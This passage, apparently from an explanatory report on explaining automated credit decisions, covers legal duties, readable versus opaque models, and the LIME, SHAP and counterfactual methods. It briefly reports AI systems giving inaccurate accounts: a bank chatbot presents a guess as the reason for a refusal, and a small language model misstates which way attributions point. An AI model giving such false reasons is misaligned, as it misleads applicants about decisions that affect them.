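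The study varied two features of an explanation. A factual explanation gives the factors that produced the outcome, while a counterfactual one describes what would have led to a different outcome. A local explanation concerns the worker's own case, and a global one describes how the system works in general. The Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo gives examples in which the system has fined a rider for a late delivery:

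| Type | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Factual | Your delivery was three minutes late, so the rules require a fine |
| Counterfactual | You would have avoided the fine if you had accepted only orders you could finish on time |
| Local | This delivery was 3 minutes and 15 seconds late |
| Global | Late deliveries are generally grounds for a fine |

Riders accepted the decision more readily when the explanation was counterfactual instead of factual, or local instead of global. Combining the two reduced these gains. A follow-up study with a simpler scenario confirmed the pattern. Dong-A Ilbo reports that riders who received both kinds became averse to the decision, but the paper's abstract claims only that the combination reduced the positive effects.

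Yang and colleagues attribute the result to cognitive load, meaning that riders had too much to take in at once. Their example fits this explanation only loosely. It contrasts a message full of phrases such as "latency in the downtown zone" with advice to a rider called Alex to accept the next two orders within 30 seconds. The second message is shorter and plainer, but it also addresses Alex personally and tells him how to get a better result, so it resembles the combination that did less well in the experiment. Length and jargon may matter as much as the type of explanation.

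Acceptance is also different from understanding. The advice to Alex doesn't explain why his rating is falling, so he could follow it without knowing what went wrong. A rider who reads that he should have taken fewer orders may wrongly accept the fine when the restaurant caused the delay. A platform has an interest in workers accepting its decisions, but an explanation is successful if it leads a rider to dispute a wrongful fine.

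The applicant's letter is both local and counterfactual, so the experiment is a reason to keep it short. But she can read it at home, while a rider may have to read his message in traffic. The bank would have to test the letter on applicants to find out how well they understand it.

### What AI developers require of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have written their own requirements for their language models, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Both companies treat transparency mainly as a matter of honesty, and both allow their models to keep some things secret.

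The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the harm from a model's errors. OpenAI wants its models to be forthright about their knowledge, confidence, capabilities and actions. They should not mislead users by stating falsehoods or withholding something that would change the user's understanding. By default, however, they keep confidential OpenAI's non-public policies, the instructions that OpenAI or a business has given them, and their hidden chain of thought. A model may decline to reveal its instructions, but it must not invent false ones to satisfy the user.

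Anthropic likewise forbids Claude to lie about itself or its reasoning but lets it withhold information. Claude may keep a business's instructions confidential but may not deny that it has any. A business can give Claude another name and personality but cannot have it claim to be human to someone who sincerely asks. Anthropic also in effect requires Claude's reasoning trace to be faithful. Claude may explore ideas freely in the trace, but the trace should lead into the final answer and reflect what actually drives Claude's behaviour. Few users can check whether it does, because Anthropic gives outside developers at most a summary of the trace.

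Under either company's rules, the bank's chatbot could decline to repeat the bank's instructions, but it could not present a guess about the applicant's debt as the reason the bank rejected her application. These rules cover only what a model tells people, so they don't require the bank to give the chatbot her score.

They are also targets. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company does not claim that its models already behave this way perfectly. In OpenAI's own evaluation of how often its models comply with the whole Spec, which covers much more than transparency, GPT-4o scored 72 per cent, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. The company expects that part of the rise since GPT-4o is due to changes in the Spec since it trained the older models.

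### What the law requires

The law gives the applicant firmer claims. US creditors must give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, they may not merely tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score, so "You scored 415 and needed 450" would not be enough by itself.

In the European Union, a person's best-established right to information about an automated decision comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When a company makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, lawyers disputed whether this meant an explanation of the person's own case or only a general description of the system.

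In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what a person must be told about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or data-protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

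The applicant's letter is close to what the Court described. It names the data that decided her application and gives the score she would have had without the recent move. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. So the bank's process may still count as solely automated even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

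The EU's AI Act adds duties to inform different people. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems, which include most systems that score people's creditworthiness, to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations. This helps the loan officer more than the applicant. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. The bank's app would have to make clear that the applicant is talking to a machine, but Article 50 doesn't require an explanation of why she was refused.

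Article 86 does let her ask the organisation that made a decision about her for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated, so the right could cover cases that the GDPR doesn't. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

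According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit scoring, so the bank has until then to comply with Article 13. Article 50 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. When the European Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it offered extra time under that article only for marking AI-generated content from systems already on the market.

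It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The article is in a later chapter, on remedies, and the Commission's proposal kept its original date of 2 August 2026. But the right exists only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the proposal postponed the chapter containing the classification rules. A bank could therefore argue that nobody can use Article 86 against it before December 2027. Until a court or regulator settles the point, an applicant has a safer claim under the GDPR, which does not depend on how the AI Act classifies the system.

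## Choosing between a readable model and an opaque one

The bank owes its applicants reasons and can supply them in two ways. It can score applications with a model so simple that the calculation contains the reason, as the points system does, or it can use an opaque model and attach a post-hoc explanation. With a readable model, the explanation is faithful as long as whoever writes the letter copies the calculation correctly. The usual objection is that readable models predict less well. Researchers have measured the difference for systems that score cases. Readability has different drawbacks in language models, which a later section covers.

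### What a readable model looks like

The points system is a scorecard, which is a short list of facts with a whole number of points for each. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints one with five lines that estimates whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. It adds a point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 on release. It subtracts a point from anyone aged 40 or over. The total, s, converts to a risk:

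risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1−s))

A total of 1 means a 50 per cent risk, and a total of 2 means 73.1 per cent. An algorithm chose the facts and the points on the card from data, though the card looks like something a parole officer might have drawn up.

A small decision tree is readable for a different reason. Each person's answers follow one path to a prediction, so the reader can ignore the other branches.

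A generalized additive model keeps the sum but replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

s = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The bank's scorecard deducts 60 points from someone who moved 11 months ago and nothing from someone who moved 13 months ago. An additive model could instead deduct 70 points in the first month and shrink the deduction to zero over two years. The model has one graph per feature, where a reader can look up that feature's contribution. If two features matter in combination, the model can include a term for the pair, shown as a heatmap. The best-known modern version, the Explainable Boosting Machine, builds its curves from many small decision trees. According to *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), several additive models can be about equally accurate yet have quite different graphs, so a developer has some freedom to pick the one that users follow most easily.

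A readable model also has to use inputs that its readers understand. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets. They then took the ten most predictive features, kept the five most understandable and fitted models to those. They report that accuracy stayed high, but they have not yet tested whether users find the resulting explanations clearer.

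### A three-rule list worked by hand

COMPAS is a commercial questionnaire-based score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin sets against it a list that an algorithm called CORELS produced from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
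2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A hypothetical defendant is a 22-year-old man with two prior offences. He is too old for rule 1, but rule 2 fits his age and record, so the prediction is an arrest and the later rules don't matter. His lawyer can see what would change the prediction. If one of the offences belonged to someone else with the same name, neither rule 2 nor rule 3 would apply, and the prediction would be no arrest. It would also be no arrest if he were 24. A judge can see that the list doesn't take into account how serious the current charge is. COMPAS doesn't either, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

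The list's less attractive features are just as easy to see. It predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for a woman of the same age who also has no record. Defendants can object to this rule because they can read it, but being readable doesn't make it fair.

CORELS chooses its rules by minimising a quantity with two parts:

share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

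*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares rule lists with COMPAS. The method applies a penalty, λ, for each rule in a list. In this comparison λ was 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct at least half a per cent of the training cases to be included. Over ten rounds of testing on cases held back from training, the rule lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0 per cent. The difference is negligible, since results varied by nearly two percentage points from round to round. Both wrongly predicted arrest much more often for black defendants than for white ones.

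Simplicity also reduces clerical mistakes. COMPAS requires more than 130 items of information. If clerks mistype one item in a hundred, and the mistakes are independent, about 73 per cent of questionnaires with 130 items will contain at least one error. For a model that needs only age, sex and number of prior offences, the figure is 3 per cent.

This comparison shows that three rules can match COMPAS, a secret commercial product. Rudin herself notes that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The comparison doesn't show how the rules would perform against the most accurate model that anyone could fit to the same records, so it doesn't prove that readable models match opaque ones, although people often cite it as proof.

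### Breiman's claim and Rudin's reply

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that modellers generally have to choose between simplicity and accuracy, because "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods" (quoted in Rudin, 2025, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*). He called this conflict the Occam dilemma. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, which he invented, combine many trees and predict better than a single tree, but he thought nobody could follow fifty trees at once.

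Rudin's reply uses another of Breiman's own observations, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best model's.

Her argument starts from noise in the data. Two borrowers may have identical records, yet one repays while the other loses her job and defaults. A model that uses only their records can't be right about both. Such noise makes a model's measured error more variable, and complex models perform worse because they fit accidents in the training data that don't recur. The modeller therefore has to use a simpler family of models, in which a larger share of the candidates perform about equally well, so the Rashomon set is large.

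A large set of nearly equally accurate models is likely to contain a simple one. Suppose an accurate model includes a wiggly curve relating default to age. Many slightly different curves will be nearly as accurate, and some will be smoother. If the set extends far enough from the original curve, it will include one that a person can understand at a glance. The modeller can then avoid Breiman's dilemma by choosing a model that is both accurate and simple.

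The argument requires two conditions:

- The outcomes are noisy enough to make the Rashomon set large.
- The simple family can closely approximate the complex one.

Lending clearly meets the noise condition, but whether it meets the other condition depends on the data. Suppose a recent move predicts trouble repaying only for people who have also changed jobs, and only in certain towns. An additive model, which has separate curves for moving, employment and town, cannot represent that pattern. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models give up accuracy for readability on data where combinations of several features dominate.

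Even when both conditions hold, a simple model may be less accurate than the best one, because the Rashomon set includes every model within the chosen margin of the best. With a margin of two percentage points, the simple model could make up to 20 more mistakes in every 1,000 decisions. A good simple model probably exists, but there is no guarantee that anyone will find it. A bank therefore has to measure how much accuracy it would lose by using a simple model.

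Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and readability partly because he compared complex models with very crude simple ones. A linear model forces risk to rise or fall steadily with age, but the risk of rearrest falls with age and then levels off. Breiman's own tree-building method, CART, chose its questions by rules of thumb because the computers of 1984 could hardly do better, and it often failed to find more accurate trees of the same size.

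Bruce Hoadley, one of Breiman's original commentators, had already reported a counterexample from credit scoring. He worked at Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, and found that every scorecard he fitted with between 27 and 36 characteristics did equally well on test data. His best one slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception. In 2018, FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed as well as opaque ones on FICO's data, and the additive model her team submitted won a prize. This is somewhat encouraging for the bank, though her team had a stake in the result.

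Rudin concedes that images and language are different. Whether a photograph contains a chair doesn't vary, so the input determines the label and there is little noise to make the Rashomon set large. Very complex neural networks dominate both fields. In 2018 she had argued that even image classifiers could be partly readable, and described one that identifies a bird by comparing its head, throat and feathers with stored examples from each species. It was about as accurate as the network it came from, but it is still too large to fit on an index card, which is roughly her standard for a simple model elsewhere.

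### What a difference of 0.02 means

Studies of the trade-off mostly report accuracy or AUC. Accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other. If 90 per cent of loan applicants would repay, a model that approves everybody is 90 per cent accurate even though it can't identify who would default.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who repays, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two defaulters have risk scores of 0.7 and 0.4, and three people who repaid have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The model gives the defaulter the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so its AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83. The face classifier's AUC was 0.954.

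A difference of 0.02 in accuracy means 20 more correct decisions per 1,000. A difference in AUC has no fixed conversion, because AUC measures how well a model ranks pairs of applicants, while a bank refuses everyone whose risk is above a threshold. For a rough figure, suppose that 10,000 people apply, that 1,000 of them would default, and that the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. The bank sets its threshold so that it refuses a fifth of the 9,000 good customers. With an AUC of 0.80, it also refuses about 636 of the 1,000 defaulters. With an AUC of 0.82, it refuses about 675, which prevents roughly 40 more defaults without turning away any more good customers.

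In real data, one model's advantage over another may lie mostly near the decision threshold or mostly far from it, and only an advantage near the threshold changes decisions. Two models with the same AUC or accuracy can therefore differ in the cases where predictions affect the decision.

### How large the gap is

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes an early comparison of readable models with combinations of many models, which Johansson and colleagues carried out in 2011 on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks. On average, the best opaque method, random forests, beat the best readable one by less than 5 per cent in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC. Garouani and colleagues call this a limited penalty. But a gap near either limit would be large for a bank, which could make almost 50 more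 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions.

*It's Just Not That Simple*, a 2022 study by Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, compared opaque and readable models on two public policy problems. In one, a school must predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students will fail, and can give extra tutoring to a quarter of them. In the other, tax assessors in King County, Washington, want to find houses worth at least $645,000, and can inspect a quarter of about 21,600. The researchers fitted three opaque models and four readable ones to each dataset, then measured their accuracy and their precision in the top quarter. This precision is the share of correct predictions among the quarter of cases a model ranks highest, which are the cases the school or assessors would act on.

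| Task | Measure | Best readable model | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Students | Precision in top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Houses | Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Houses | Precision in top quarter | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The readable model did almost as well as the opaque one for the students but not for the houses, even though accuracy differed by less than 0.01 before rounding. With 5,400 inspections, the opaque model would find about 4,590 expensive houses and the readable one about 4,212, a difference of 378. However, the readable models in this study were linear models and a decision tree, which is close to the narrow notion of simplicity that Rudin criticises in Breiman. An additive model might have closed part of the gap.

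Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the readable models better. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property, and asked them to predict what a model would conclude about a student or house. On average, participants did no better with readable models than with opaque ones, and they found the readable ones more confusing. When asked which feature mattered most, many people who saw a decision tree named the question at the top, whether or not it mattered most. A bank that chooses a readable model for its faithful explanations still has to put those explanations into words that applicants understand.

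Since then, opaque models have improved. For years the strongest models for tables were boosted trees, such as those built with XGBoost and CatBoost, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Tabular foundation models now compete with boosted trees. The best known is TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of synthetic datasets (*Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression*, 2026). A user gives it the bank's old loans and a new application, and it predicts the outcome without further training. *TabPFN* (2025), an account written for statisticians, quotes the developers' claim that the model beats all previous methods by a wide margin on datasets of up to 10,000 rows.

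Other researchers have found smaller gains. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 over 49 classification datasets and XGBoost 0.828, a difference of 0.026 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.010 to 0.047). *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical advantage of tabular foundation models over boosted trees at two to four percentage points of accuracy, but adds that boosted trees may still be preferable for large, well-labelled problems in a single field. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that the newer TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. That count suggests a consistent advantage but doesn't show how large it is.

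In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on data about diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885), but lower on two collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792). A developer therefore can't assume that the newest opaque model is the most accurate for a given task.

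These figures compare opaque models with each other, so they don't directly measure how much accuracy a readable model loses. They do mean that a readable model now has to be more accurate to match the best opaque one. A scorecard that equalled boosted trees in 2018 may now be two points behind the best available model. The figures count against Rudin's claim that fancy methods all perform alike on noisy data, but they don't refute her argument about the Rashomon set. A simple model that matches TabPFN may exist even if the usual fitting methods don't find it.

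Some researchers are using foundation models to help build readable models. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses an opaque model to choose which combinations of features to add to an additive model. According to *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), another system, GAMformer, uses a foundation model to estimate the additive model's curves directly. If such methods work well, the bank could use an opaque model during development and still score its applicants with a readable one.

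### The work a readable model takes

An analyst can fit boosted trees to a clean table in an afternoon. A readable model takes longer, partly because finding a good one is a harder computational problem. Even a modest table allows far too many rule lists or scorecards to try one by one. Rudin describes a collaborator who spent months making a medical scorecard by hand, adding and removing variables and rounding points. Her team's software can find an optimal or near-optimal scorecard within minutes when the number of variables is moderate.

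*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 tables of real data. It found that those designed to produce the smallest models took much longer to train, so computing time still matters when choosing a model. For predicting quantities such as prices, the most accurate methods tended to be Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula.

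Even with software to help build the model, someone who knows lending has to decide which features are meaningful, whether a curve makes sense and what counts as simple enough for a loan officer. Rudin admits that many organisations have no analysts trained to build readable models, but she argues that in high-stakes decisions, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model.

Some of this labour improves the data. Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions under New York's manholes, using dispatchers' typed notes and cable records from the nineteenth century. When the data was held constant, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. But the power company's engineers could read a simple model, and their comments exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was produced. Correcting these improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm did. An opaque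 model might also have benefited from the corrected data, but it would have given the engineers less to comment on.

An opaque model has its own labour costs, which are easy to overlook because they come later. The bank has to build a separate explanation method, test whether its explanations are faithful and repeat the tests after each update. With invented figures, a year's work might look like this:

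| Task | Readable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing features and fitting the model | 40 days | 10 days |
| Review by loan officers and a lawyer | 15 days | 15 days |
| Building and testing explanations | 0 days | 110 days |
| Total at €600 a day | €33,000 | €81,000 |

Both banks would still have to test their letters on applicants, so the table leaves that out.

### Fit both, measure the gap, price it

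Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, a white paper from Canada's Vector Institute, advise developers to prefer readable models whenever performance requirements allow. They imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2 per cent of the time and can't explain its diagnoses, and a physician who is wrong 15 per cent of the time and can. They expect most people to hesitate before trusting the tool. Yet choosing the physician would mean 130 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients, which is a lot to accept in exchange for explanations. The advice is sound when the difference in accuracy is small, so the developer has to know how large it is.

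The bank should start by fitting both kinds of model to the same loans, putting similar effort into each. The readable candidates should include an additive model and an optimised tree as well as the existing scorecard. The opaque ones should include boosted trees and a tabular foundation model. The bank should hold back the most recent loans for testing, since those most resemble the applications it will receive.

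It should then measure the gap at the threshold it will use, and separately for groups such as recent movers. Repeating the test on different samples shows whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. If it is, an analyst should look at the applications on which the two models disagree. Suppose the additive model has an AUC of 0.80 and the opaque one 0.82, and most of the disagreements concern people who have recently changed both job and address. The analyst adds a term for that combination, and the additive model's AUC rises to 0.815.

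The bank can price the gap between the models by working out what the extra mistakes cost. On the earlier assumptions, the opaque model would at first have prevented about 40 more defaults a year among 10,000 applicants. At €4,000 each, that is worth €160,000, far more than the €48,000 in labour that the readable model saves, so if the bank had stopped at its first attempt, it would have concluded that the opaque model was cheaper. After the analyst's improvement, the opaque model prevents only about 10 more defaults, worth €40,000, and the readable model is cheaper overall.

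An applicant who gets a false reason may pay off the wrong debt, as the chatbot's user did, and that loss won't appear in the bank's accounts. In medicine, the extra mistakes may be missed cancers, and knowing what analysts charge per day won't settle how many of those an explanation is worth. A company that sells predictions from a secret model also has little reason to look for a readable alternative. Rudin therefore suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well. She also suggests a weaker rule requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule would be easier to enforce, because a regulator wouldn't have to decide what counts as equal performance. It would also give applicants and courts the figure they need to judge whether the opacity is justified.

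## Explaining an opaque model's decision from outside

A bank that adopts an opaque model for its extra accuracy still owes refused applicants a reason, but nobody can find that reason by inspecting the model. The bank can only alter an application, run the model again and see how the score changes. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, the best-known post-hoc methods for predictors, all work this way. They differ in which changes they try and how they summarise the results.

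A small invented model is enough to compare them. It uses only income and debt to calculate an approval score between 0 and 1. A bank lends if the score is 0.70 or above. A man with an income of €40,000 and a debt of €8,000 scores 0.60, so the bank refuses him.

### LIME: a simple model of the neighbourhood

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure, which for a loan would run as follows:

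1. Make many altered copies of the application, such as one with an income of €39,000 and a debt of €9,500.
2. Run the opaque model on each copy and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few features to the recorded scores, counting the nearest copies most.
5. Report the weights in that sum as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

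Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the opaque model's score for copy z, g(z) is the simple model's score, π(z) is the copy's closeness to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For the refused man, LIME's simple model might add 0.02 to his score for each extra €1,000 of income and subtract 0.025 for each extra €1,000 of debt.

LIME can expose bad models that score well in testing. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 per cent of posts held back for testing. For one post, LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The classifier would probably have failed on posts from other sources.

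LIME's user has to decide how similar a copy must be to the original case to count. The bank's old scorecard gives the same score to all copies of the woman's application with three to five months at the address, so a narrow neighbourhood containing only those copies gives her move no weight. A wide neighbourhood also includes copies with more than twelve months at the address and gives the move a large weight. The move decided her case, so the narrow setting would produce a false explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful simple explanation if a model's behaviour is highly non-linear even close to the case.

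### SHAP: sharing out the score

SHAP uses the Shapley value, an idea from game theory that divides a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players and the difference between an applicant's score and the average score as the winnings.

The calculation needs a score for the applicant when some of his features are unknown. Most models can't run with blanks, so SHAP fills them in with values from a background set of other people and averages the resulting scores. Suppose the background set contains two past applicants. Anna earned €25,000 and owed €2,000, while Boris earned €20,000 and owed €20,000.

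| Known about the man | Score with Anna's values in the blanks | Score with Boris's values in the blanks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Income | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Debt | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the bank learns his income first, the score rises from 0.30 to 0.50, and learning his debt then raises it to 0.60, so income adds 0.20 and debt adds 0.10. If the bank learns his debt first, the score falls from 0.30 to 0.20, and learning his income then raises it to 0.60, so debt subtracts 0.10 and income adds 0.40. The Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over both orders, so income gets (0.20 + 0.40) ÷ 2 = 0.30 and debt gets (0.10 − 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.

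With n features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average score when only those features are known. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. If the model has two features, this share is always one half.

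Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions, only this one has all three of these properties. The contributions add up exactly to the score, here 0.30 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.60. A feature that is absent is assigned zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other features, its contribution does not fall. These properties don't guarantee that the explanation answers the applicant's question.

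Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so software usually estimates Shapley values. One estimator, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted sum to sampled combinations of features, much as LIME does, but with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived to recover the Shapley values. They also note that Datta, Sen and Zick's method, which Durán and Pozzi applied to Mr X's income, is nearly identical to an older way of sampling Shapley values.

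### Counterfactuals: the nearest successful application

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, illustrate counterfactual explanations with someone whom a lender refused on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. Their method looks for an altered application x′ that is as close as possible to the real one, x, but gets the target score y′. It minimises

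λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises straying from the real application. The program raises λ until the altered application's score is close enough to the target. Distance is the sum of the changes, each divided by how much that feature typically varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical gap between a person's value and the median. This distance tends to produce answers that change only one or two features, so they are easy to put in a letter.

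Suppose the refused man would reach 0.70 either with a debt of €4,000 or with an income of €45,000. If the deviation is €5,000 for debt and €8,000 for income, paying off €4,000 is a distance of 0.8 and earning €5,000 more is a distance of 0.625. The program would therefore suggest the pay rise, although he may find it much easier to pay off the €4,000. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals and considering which features a person can change.

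The choice of distance can greatly change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. One Black student had a grade-point average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With a distance that ignored the features' different scales, the closest case with an average prediction was a white student with a grade-point average of 5.3, which is off the usual four-point scale. With the scaled distance, it was a white student with an exam score of 33.5.

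Race changed in the counterfactuals for both Black students, which shows that the predictions for them depended on race. It did not change for the three white students, but Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding that race was irrelevant in those cases. A counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on.

### What an applicant can act on

Repaying half of his debt would get the refused man the loan. But a bank using Shapley values would tell him that the debt contributed nothing to his score, and he could reasonably conclude that repaying it would be pointless. Both explanations are correct. The Shapley value is zero because it averages one fall and one rise in the score when the bank learns that he owes €8,000. It doesn't measure how the score would change if he owed less.

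An attribution divides up the difference between his score and other people's. It helps a developer see what the model relies on, and it might lead an auditor to a feature that shouldn't be there. A counterfactual shows him what to change, so it is the one he can act on, if he can make the change and the bank still uses the same model when he reapplies. It can also help him contest the decision, for instance if the bank's record is wrong and he never owed more than €4,000.

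### When the methods disagree

For the same model and application, LIME gave the man's debt a clear negative weight and SHAP gave it zero. Such conflicts are common. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods, and 21 had seen the methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled that a bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

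Krishna and colleagues compared six methods for explaining a model's decisions, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on court, credit, news and image data. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS court records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, and more still on text. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked regions almost identically. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

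More recent credit studies find partial agreement. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a combination of models on 32,581 loan applications. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but did not reliably rank them in the same order. This overlap is only modestly above chance, since two random lists of ten from the model's 17 input columns would share about six. *XALIGN* (2026) plots explanations for many German Credit applicants together and finds that the two methods agree on the overall direction of the effects of loan size and duration, though KernelSHAP concentrates the effects in a few high values and LIME spreads them out. Such agreement may be enough for a developer, but an applicant needs a correct explanation of one decision.

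*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more. The bank would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

A bank that has settled on one method still has to turn the method's numbers into words. Pratama and Tseng gave the four most important features to a small language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, and asked for a short rationale. In one case they audited, the model described three of the four features as raising the risk when the attributions had them lowering it. One case from a model this small can't establish how often this happens, but it supports their advice to check the text against the numbers before anyone relies on it.

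### The baseline

The man's debt gets zero when the background contains both Anna and Boris. It gets −0.20 if the background contains only Anna, who owed little, and +0.20 if it contains only Boris, who owed a lot. Income gets 0.30 in all three cases. A bank could therefore make the debt look harmful, irrelevant or helpful by choosing the background, without changing the model or the application.

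The same thing happens with a model that anyone can read. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that, for a weighted sum, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. The woman whom the scorecard refused lost 15 points for debt. If applicants lose 25 points on average, SHAP would give her debt a value of +10. Approved applicants might be a better background for explaining a refusal, since the refused applicant wants to know why she wasn't one of them.

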